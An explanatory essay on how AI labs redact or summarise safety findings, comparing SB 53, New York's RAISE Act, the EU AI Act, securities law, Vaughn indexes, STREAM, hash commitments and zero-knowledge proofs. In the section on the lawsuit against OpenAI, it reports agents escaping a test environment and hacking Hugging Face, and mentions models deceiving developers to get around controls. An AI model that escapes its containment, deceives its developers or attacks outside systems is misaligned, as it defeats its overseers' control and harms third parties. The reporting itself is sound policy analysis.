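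A lab can also avoid the redaction rules by summarising. SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments, and leaving a bad result out of a summary is not redaction. In that case, only the ban on misleading statements protects readers.

California receives some information that the public does not. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Because they are only summaries, the office doesn't necessarily see the evidence behind them.

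The size threshold may leave out more models than legislators expected. In a December article, Jared Kaplan put the training compute of most Claude models released in 2026 below 10^26 operations. If Anthropic counts operations the way the law does, those models are not frontier models under SB 53, and the law did not require the company to publish transparency reports for them or to describe redactions in their system cards. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition of a frontier model.

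### The lawsuit against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. SB 53 did not cover the incident, and Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most of the incidents that a lab must report under SB 53 involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, which a lab must report only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

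California Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

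Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight. He also alleges that it responded to his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications", and refused to detail all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI had admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

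OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that California's suit singles out the company over a problem every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports since the Hugging Face hack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The claims are still allegations, but the case shows that a lab can be sued over a misleading assurance even where SB 53 does not apply. General law also offers stronger remedies than SB 53, under which the penalty is only a fine. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. If his account of the subpoenas is right, even a state that can demand documents may at first receive redacted ones.

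### New York's RAISE Act

Labs do not have to follow New York's RAISE Act until it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026. The amendments align the Act with California's law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). As in California, a lab may redact its transparency report to protect trade secrets, among other things, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

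New York is stricter than California on reporting deadlines and repeat offences. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts New York's maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The more important difference may be that New York gave its Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules. The department could specify how much a lab must explain about a redaction, which California left unclear. The department opened registration for large developers in November. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported.

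The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience with confidential documents. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing labs' confidential safety reports with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which takes effect in 2027.

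### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The documentation covers the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data, training compute and training time. In its GPT-4 notice, OpenAI withheld most of these details from everyone outside the company. Officials who receive the documentation must protect any trade secrets in it.

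The public gets a summary of the content used for training. The Commission's template for this summary includes a list of the web domains from which the company collected the most text. For a large company, the list covers the top 10% of domains. The summary contains more than most labs publish by choice, but it does not include the model's size or training compute.

The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose a systemic risk, so their developers must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. This threshold is a tenth of California's, so the Act can cover models that SB 53 does not. Developers can demonstrate compliance by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary document that the Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta declined.

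A company that signs the Code's safety chapter gives the AI Office an unredacted copy of its safety framework and a report on the risks of each model the chapter covers. It publishes summaries of these only as far as the public needs them to assess or reduce systemic risk. It may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the Code does not require it to mark or explain each removal.

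The EU and California therefore have opposite weaknesses. EU officials can read the full framework, but the public may see a summary with no sign of what is missing. In California, the public should see that a redaction exists, but perhaps nobody in government has read the redacted text.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Answering a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information is one ground for a fine. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

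### Silence and half-truths in securities law

A lab that sells shares to the public also has duties to investors. The leading US case on what companies may leave out is *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in 2024. A Macquarie subsidiary stored high-sulphur fuel oil. In 2016 the UN's shipping agency adopted a limit on sulphur in ships' fuel from 2020, which threatened demand for the oil. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its filings. In 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, and its share price fell by about 41%.

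Moab, an investor, argued that Macquarie had committed fraud by leaving out a trend that government rules required it to discuss. The Court held that such a "pure omission" does not violate Rule 10b-5(b), part of the main anti-fraud rule. Rule 10b-5(b) prohibits false statements and half-truths, which are statements that mislead investors because they leave out a necessary fact. The Court compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them only that he had dessert.

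If Larch were a listed company, it would commit a pure omission by publishing nothing about the break-ins. If it wrote "our security tests went well" without mentioning them, it might be telling a half-truth. An announced omission, such as "We are withholding some test results", falls somewhere between these. It is a statement, and an investor could argue that it implied the results were routine. Larch would be safer if it added that the results were important, since the investor could no longer claim to have thought they were routine.

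The investor would also have to show that the missing fact was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the overall picture. A finding that alarms safety researchers may not meet that standard if it has little effect on the company's business. Under Rule 10b-5, the investor must also prove that the company acted deliberately or recklessly.

Silence is riskier in a registration statement such as an S-1. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the statement omits a required material fact, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

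In its November S-1, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its early warning threshold for automated AI research. Courts have sometimes found it misleading for a company to describe a problem as a mere possibility when it has already happened. In 2023, a federal appeals court allowed investors to pursue such a claim against Facebook. The company had warned that people might misuse its users' data, but the firm Cambridge Analytica had already done so.

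An investor might try the same argument against Anthropic, because METR thought the company's July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, but "plausibly" is a weak basis for a lawsuit. Anthropic could reply that crossing the threshold is a matter of judgment, and that "imminently" gave investors nearly the same warning. It could not rely on the protection Congress gave companies' forecasts, because that protection excludes initial public offerings.

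### Redacted contracts

Listed companies must file their important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes them. A company may redact terms without the SEC's prior permission if the terms are not material and are of a type that it treats as private or confidential. It must mark the contract as redacted in its list of exhibits, state this reason on the contract's first page, and use brackets to show where it removed text. SEC staff can then ask for the unredacted contract and an explanation of why the missing terms are not material.

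For an AI company, these rules could apply to the prices in a contract for computing power. They do not apply to risk reports, which are not normally filed as exhibits. A reader of a redacted contract knows that the company considers the missing terms immaterial and that a regulator can check, whereas SB 53 allows a lab to redact the most important result in a report without disclosing that it is important.

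The SEC's approach would not transfer directly to safety reports. The SEC doesn't let companies redact material contract terms, and the same rule could force labs to publish instructions for making a pathogen. A safety regulator would have to let labs withhold some material information and require them to say that it is material.

### Should the duties be stricter?

*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as an approach in which labs choose and disclose their own safety practices and the government verifies their claims. According to the paper, California still has to decide how detailed labs' frameworks should be. Redactions go mostly unverified, because the law does not require anyone to read the full text. This is the best argument for stricter duties. Another is that the $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Even OpenAI, which had opposed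 SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

Opponents of stricter duties can point out that a detailed notice may reveal the secret it describes, and that each extra copy of a full report increases the risk of a leak. Compulsory notices can also discourage a lab from running a test if it might have to admit that it withheld the result.

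Stricter liability could make reports less informative too. The law firm ZwillGen warns clients that misleading statements may now bring civil liability, and that excessive redaction may undercut their disclosures. A cautious lawyer could respond by cutting frank sentences from a voluntary report so that no one can sue the lab by claiming they are misleading.

A duty to state whether an omission is material might also face a challenge under the US First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that parts of a California law probably violated that limit by making social media companies report how they define categories such as hate speech. A lab could argue that a judgment about materiality, like those definitions, is an opinion. The government could answer that companies already make such judgments whenever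 they redact a contract.

These objections apply mainly to rules about what a lab must publish. They are weaker if a regulator compares the public and full versions in confidence, which is close to what the British parliamentary committee asked of Anthropic. The regulator would need good security and staff who understand the evidence, and a lab that feared prosecution might still avoid some tests. But rivals and attackers would learn nothing from the comparison unless the regulator leaked it, and the EU already receives unredacted frameworks in confidence.

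### The regimes compared

| Regime | Must the lab mark the gap? | Must it give a reason? | Who sees the full text? | What happens if the notice misleads? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes, for redactions in required documents; no, for details left out of a summary | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | The lab, which must keep it for five years; the attorney general in an investigation | Up to $1 million per violation for a large developer, unless the statement was in good faith and reasonable |
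| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Modelled on California's rules | Modelled on California's rules | The Department of Financial Services could address this in its rules | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | No | No | The AI Office, which receives unredacted frameworks from signatories and can request technical documentation | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million for misleading the regulator; no specific fine for a misleading notice to the public |
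| US securities law, statements to investors | Not in general, but a registration statement must include all required material facts | No | The company | Investors or the SEC can sue over a material half-truth |
| US securities law, redacted contracts | Yes, with brackets, a notice on the first page and a mark in the exhibit list | Yes, in standard wording | The company and the other party; SEC staff on request | SEC staff can challenge the redaction, and investors can sue if the missing term made a statement materially misleading |

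## How can a notice say more without giving the secret away?

A precise description of withheld information can reveal some of it. If a lab writes "We have removed the name of the virus that our model helped a novice to enhance", it hides the virus's name but discloses that the model can help a novice enhance a virus. METR ran into this problem in its November assessment of Anthropic, and California's SB 53 makes an exception for it. But some details are much riskier to give than others, and labs could usually add several without giving the secret away.

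### Six levels of detail

Suppose a lab has removed a model's score on a test about enhancing pathogens. It can describe the omission at six levels.

| Level | What the lab could write | What the description might give away |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | "We have removed something from this report." | That the lab has something to hide |
| Category | "It is a score on a biological test." | That the lab runs such tests |
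| Place | A black box in the table of results | The length of the missing text and what it sits beside |
| Reason | "The score could encourage misuse." | That the score is probably high |
| Dependent claims | "We relied on it when we chose the model's safeguards." | Which evidence mattered most to the lab |
| Direction | "It makes the model look more dangerous than the rest of the table does." | Roughly where the score lies |

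Readers can judge from the last two levels together whether the omission is material. These levels are often safe to disclose because they describe the lab's argument and not the hidden text. For example, an attacker can do little with knowing that a score influenced the choice of safeguards.

A lab can usually say whether a withheld result is good or bad news without revealing the result, unless it has only a few possible values. If the lab says a score from 0 to 100 is bad news, the score could still be any of dozens of numbers. But if the lab is withholding whether a well-known trick gets past the model's safeguards, saying whether the news is good or bad reveals the answer.

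When describing a single omission would expose it, a lab can describe several together. For example, it can write, "Taken as a whole, the ten redactions in this section make the risk look somewhat higher," so that readers know which way to adjust without learning what any one item is. Before seeing the results, the lab should also decide when it will disclose the direction of this effect, so that a refusal to do so isn't a sign of bad news.

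Even a short list can tell readers what kinds of information were withheld and whether the omissions affect the conclusions. After METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Lucas Sato listed in an online comment what METR had redacted: details and wording of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. He added that none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions.

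### The Vaughn index

US government agencies have had to produce a more demanding kind of list since 1973. Robert Vaughn, a law professor, had used the Freedom of Information Act to request the Civil Service Commission's evaluations of how federal agencies managed their staff. The Commission refused, and told the court in general terms that the law exempted the records. In *Vaughn v. Rosen*, a federal appeals court objected that Vaughn could not argue against a claim about documents only the government had seen, and that a judge would have had to search them without help from an informed opponent. The court therefore told the government to itemise what it was withholding and give a specific justification for each part.

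Lawyers call the result a Vaughn index. An entry typically gives a record's date, author, recipient, length and general subject, the exemption the agency relies on, and the harm it expects from disclosure. The court foresaw the problem METR later had, and did not require descriptions that would themselves reveal the secret. Sometimes an agency can't even admit that a record exists. *Phillippi v. CIA*, a 1976 case about a secret ship, established that the agency must then publicly explain its refusal as fully as it can. A judge may also read the records in private.

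Larch, the hypothetical lab whose model broke into seven of ten practice networks, could write an entry like this: "We have withheld one table on page 41, which gives the results of the network test, because it shows which defences failed. We relied on these results in rating the risk from cyberattacks, and they raised the rating." An attacker would learn nothing from this about how to break into a network.

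Liam Byrne wanted Anthropic to explain each redaction in METR's assessment, which is close to asking for a Vaughn index. METR had already provided part of one in its table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

An index doesn't prove that its entries are accurate or that it lists everything. In court, the person who requested the records can challenge the agency's search, and the judge can compare an entry with the record and order the record's release. Larch's index would have no such checks unless a regulator or outside reviewer could do the same.

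### A witness in place of a detail

When a lab can't publish a detail, STREAM, the 2025 standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, lets it show the detail to an independent witness and print the witness's statement instead. In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues set 28 criteria, and a report scores a full point, half a point or nothing on each. The lab loses no credit for leaving out a detail if its report confirms that the witness saw that specific detail.

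STREAM can therefore give credit for an admitted omission, which the Foundation Model Transparency Index does not. This credit is hard to exploit because the lab must find an outsider willing to make a statement under its own name. Some labs could do this with little extra work. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares three model reports with the standard, notes that several developers already share many details of their tests with outside bodies such as national AI safety institutes.

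STREAM also offers a way to report where a score falls relative to a threshold without giving the score itself. It asks labs to state which scores would count as strong evidence that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. In one of its examples, novices with a science degree score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert skill, while a higher score is weak evidence of danger and calls for more tests. A lab that had published this threshold in advance could withhold the exact score, report whether it was below 60%, and have the witness confirm it.

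The first version of the standard covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using it to judge whether a model is safe. A lab could earn full marks for clearly reporting a badly designed test. The witness may also have checked the redacted detail without checking the argument around it.

### The GPT-4 notice, item by item

In its GPT-4 notice, OpenAI disclosed the existence and category of five omissions and gave the same two reasons for all of them. The table shows how OpenAI could have covered the other levels. The reasons and directions in the table are hypothetical, because only OpenAI knows the true ones.

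| Item | Place | Reason | Dependent claims | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and size | "After the words 'Transformer-style model'" | "Competition" | "None of our test scores" | "No effect on our view of the risks" |
| Hardware | "After the account of the model's design" | "Competition" | "None" | "No effect" |
| Training compute | "The horizontal axis of two forecasting charts, where GPT-4 counts as 1" | "Competition, and concern about speeding up others" | "None of the forecasts, which use only relative amounts" | "Would show how costly the model was, not how accurate we were" |
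| Dataset construction | "After the mention of public and licensed data" | "Competition, and legal risk if it played a part" | "Exam and benchmark scores, since the model may have seen some questions" | "Would make a few scores look less impressive" |
| Training method | "After the mention of human feedback" | "Competition" | "Our claim that exam ability comes mainly from the first stage of training" | "Supports the claim" |
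| "Or similar" | "Nowhere in particular" | "Competition" | "None" | "This covers training time and energy use, and nothing else we know of" |

Most of these entries would not have helped a rival. OpenAI had already published much of what a reader needs to fill in the column on dependent claims. For example, it disclosed that a minority of the exam problems had appeared in GPT-4's training data, and that for each exam it reported the lower of the model's scores with and without those problems. It also reported that the model did about equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after training with human feedback.

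The entry on dataset construction would have been the hardest for OpenAI to publish. It would have told readers that the missing information would make some scores less impressive. That reveals no training technique, but it gives critics something to quote. A lab may find such a sentence embarrassing, but it should not treat embarrassment as a reason for secrecy.

The closed list in the last row also has a drawback. The words "or similar" protected OpenAI from having to correct the report if it later remembered something else it had left out. A promise that it was leaving out nothing else would have removed that protection.

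### Committing to a text without showing it

Even when a notice is more detailed, readers still have to trust the lab. A cryptographic commitment lets them check later that the lab has not changed its account. It uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that give the same string, or to recover the text from the string except by guessing.

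A lab could use one as follows:

1. It writes the secret text, m, in its final form.
2. It generates a long random string, r.
3. It joins the two and computes the hash, h = H(r ‖ m), where ‖ means "followed by".
4. It publishes h and keeps r and m secret.
5. Later, it publishes r and m. Anyone can compute the hash again and check that it equals h.

The random string matters most when the secret is easy to guess. Suppose a lab blacks out the training compute figure in a report and publishes a hash of the full version, made without a random string. Readers know every other word, so they only have to guess the number. If it has two significant digits and lies between 10^24 and 10^27, there are 90 possibilities for each power of ten, or 270 in total. A laptop can insert each one into the text, compute the hash and find the match in well under a second.

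If the lab adds a random 256-bit string, each of the 270 guesses could be paired with about 10^77 possible strings, too many for anyone to try. The lab must keep the string safe, because without it the lab can't later show that the text matches the hash. It should also use a separate hash and random string for each redaction, so that it can reveal one passage without revealing the rest.

A matching hash proves that the lab had this exact text when it published h, but not that the text is true or complete. Larch could commit to a report claiming that its model broke into two networks when it broke into seven. It could also commit to two reports, one with good results and one with bad, and later open whichever suited it. Readers can catch this only if they know how many commitments the lab has made and ask about the ones it never opens.

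A commitment also doesn't help anyone judge a model today. The hash is a meaningless string of characters until the lab reveals the text, so readers still need a notice in words.

### Anthropic's ledger of software flaws

Anthropic used cryptographic commitments in 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found security flaws in widely used software. It described several flaws that the software's maintainers had already fixed. For many others, it published hashes and promised to reveal the specifics once the flaws were fixed.

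By 2 November, Anthropic's public ledger held 7,349 commitments. Anthropic reveals more about each software flaw in stages. Before it notifies the software's maintainers, the ledger shows only a hash and a date. After sending them its report, Anthropic adds the flaw's severity and the date of discovery. It names the software and the type of flaw only when the confidentiality period ends. Withdrawn entries are marked and stay in the ledger, so Anthropic can't quietly remove a commitment.

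The dates are weaker evidence than the hashes. Anthropic takes them from its own records and says a date can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. To prove when a commitment existed, an outsider needs an independent copy of the ledger, such as one from a web archive.

A commitment in the ledger is also not evidence that the finding is real, because a hash of a mistaken finding looks just like a hash of a real one. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws that Claude models reported and had confirmed 6,009, so about 6% did not hold up. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 findings to maintainers without this check, and it warns that some may be false.

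### Proving a claim without the evidence

A zero-knowledge proof goes further than a commitment, because it can show that a claim about secret information is true. In a standard illustration, you have a red ball and a green ball, and a colour-blind friend suspects that they are identical. He hides the balls behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. You then tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers he can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

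Google used a more elaborate version in March 2026. Its researchers had designed two quantum circuits (sequences of operations for a quantum computer) to break the elliptic curve cryptography that protects most cryptocurrencies. No existing quantum computer can run them. Babbush and Neven (2026) give the size of both circuits in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*. One needs fewer than 1,200 logical (error-corrected) qubits and 90 million of the most resource-intensive operations. The other needs slightly more qubits but only 70 million of those operations. They estimate that the circuits could run in minutes on a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the number previously thought necessary.

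Google withheld the circuits because they could help an attacker. It also did not want to publish the figures without support, since an unfounded claim that someone can break a currency's cryptography may damage confidence in the currency. It therefore published a zero-knowledge proof. A program takes a secret circuit, tests that it works, and counts its qubits and operations. The proof lets anyone verify, without seeing the circuit, that the program accepted one of the stated size. Symbolic Software (2026) called this a reasonable way to handle a disclosure problem with "no good precedent".

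Two weeks later, outsiders showed how much such a proof depends on its code. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security company exploited mistakes in Google's program to produce a proof that appeared to beat Google's on every measure. The program accepted claims it should have rejected, and the company had made no advance in quantum computing. Google repaired the program, and its scientific claims were unaffected, but readers of the original proof had been relying on software that could certify a false result.

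The proof also doesn't cover anything outside the program, such as the assumptions about future hardware behind the estimate of 500,000 physical qubits. Readers have to judge those assumptions for themselves.

Hiding a method gives limited protection when the published result is a strong hint. *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) reports that others matched and improved on Google's hidden circuits within two months. They may have been close already, but Google had also told them what was achievable, which Bostrom calls an idea hazard.

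An AI lab could in principle prove that a model's outputs earned a certain score from a published grading program without revealing the outputs. It would be harder to prove that the outputs came from the model the lab sells, or that its staff had tried hard to bring out the dangerous ability. And no program could have checked the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, much of which was open to several interpretations.

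### The December statement on cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the US government. The companies said they were not publishing their methods or the exact timelines of the discoveries. They also did not name the affected algorithms, but did not say they were withholding the names.

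Vague information had already caused confusion. Alexander Martin's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) describes two weeks of rumours in November, including false claims that someone had broken RSA, a widely used encryption method. One cryptographer had posted that he had seen a "very significant" result, though he added that it did not concern RSA. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. The attack in one of them would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe.

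Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. It did not say whether it meant the lattice papers. Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the papers. One sentence ruling out the lattice papers would have prevented the confusion, and the companies included one in their statement on 5 December.

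Anthropic and OpenAI relied heavily on saying what the weaknesses were not. They said the findings did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, had nothing to do with the lattice papers and were not an immediate threat to the public. These exclusions help people decide what to repair, but they also narrow an attacker's search. Because the companies recommended post-quantum standards as the remedy, an attacker could guess that the weaknesses lay in the older methods those standards replace. The NSA's advice had already suggested this, so the companies probably gave away little more.

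Whitehouse served as the kind of witness STREAM asks for, and his agency has no AI model to sell. But his agency had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, so its judgment may not have been fully independent. He referred questions about who had made the discovery, and why the details were secret, to the NSA.

Careful readers might also notice that the official reassurances ruled out different things. Three US agencies wrote that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat", which would still be true if the threat were immediate but narrow. The NSA meanwhile urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. The companies ruled out an immediate threat "to the public". Only Whitehouse said without qualification that "there is no immediate threat."

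The companies could have demonstrated some kinds of weakness without revealing their method. If an attack is practical, outsiders can create a key, and the lab can break it and return the answer. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a blog post on Anthropic's earlier cryptographic work, explains that a complete attack is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. A modest speed-up is harder to verify. A machine-checked proof can help, but experts still have to confirm that the theorem states the right claim. In this case, a public demonstration would also have identified the algorithm, which the companies were trying not to do.

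Anthropic had less need for secrecy in July because the two attacks it disclosed didn't affect any system in use. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes in detail an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and another on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type.

A commitment would have suited the December case well. The companies could have written a full account of the weaknesses, hashed it with a random string, and printed the hash in their statement. An attacker would have learned nothing from the hash. Cryptographers could later have checked whether the 5 December reassurances matched what the companies knew that day. The statement contains no commitment and gives no date for publishing more.

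### Dates for later release

Computer security researchers have long set such dates. Babbush and Neven describe the practice as a compromise between never publishing flaws and publishing them immediately. The finder keeps the details private for a limited time while others make repairs. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. A firm deadline keeps software makers from postponing repairs indefinitely.

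The same deadline would be dangerous for some secrets. Of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 2 November, it knew of fixes for only 629, or about 12%. Publishing the rest on a fixed day would give attackers many usable leads. A lab can instead wait to publish such a flaw until it is fixed, and set a date by which it will report on progress.

Fixed publication dates work better for commercial secrets than for dangerous information, because commercial secrets lose their value as rivals catch up. A lab could promise to publish a model's size and training compute two years after the model's release, and to explain any delay. A protocol for enhancing a pathogen stays dangerous, so the lab should state that it has no plan to publish the protocol.

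A safe publication date is harder to set for the cryptographic weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, but Britain's timetable gives even the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. Publishing the methods after 2030 could still do harm, because anyone who records encrypted messages now could decrypt them later. The companies could still have set a date to reconsider what to publish, as OpenAI did when it withheld GPT-2.

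Regular release would also let readers check how well they interpret notices, which they can't do now. If a lab released its redacted passages every two years, readers could compare each one with the notice that replaced it. Staff who knew this would happen might write more cautiously, which is O'Neill's worry about openness in general. A cryptographic commitment made when the passage was redacted would at least keep the lab from toning it down before release. The commitment couldn't force the lab to release the passage on schedule, but everyone would know if the lab missed the date.
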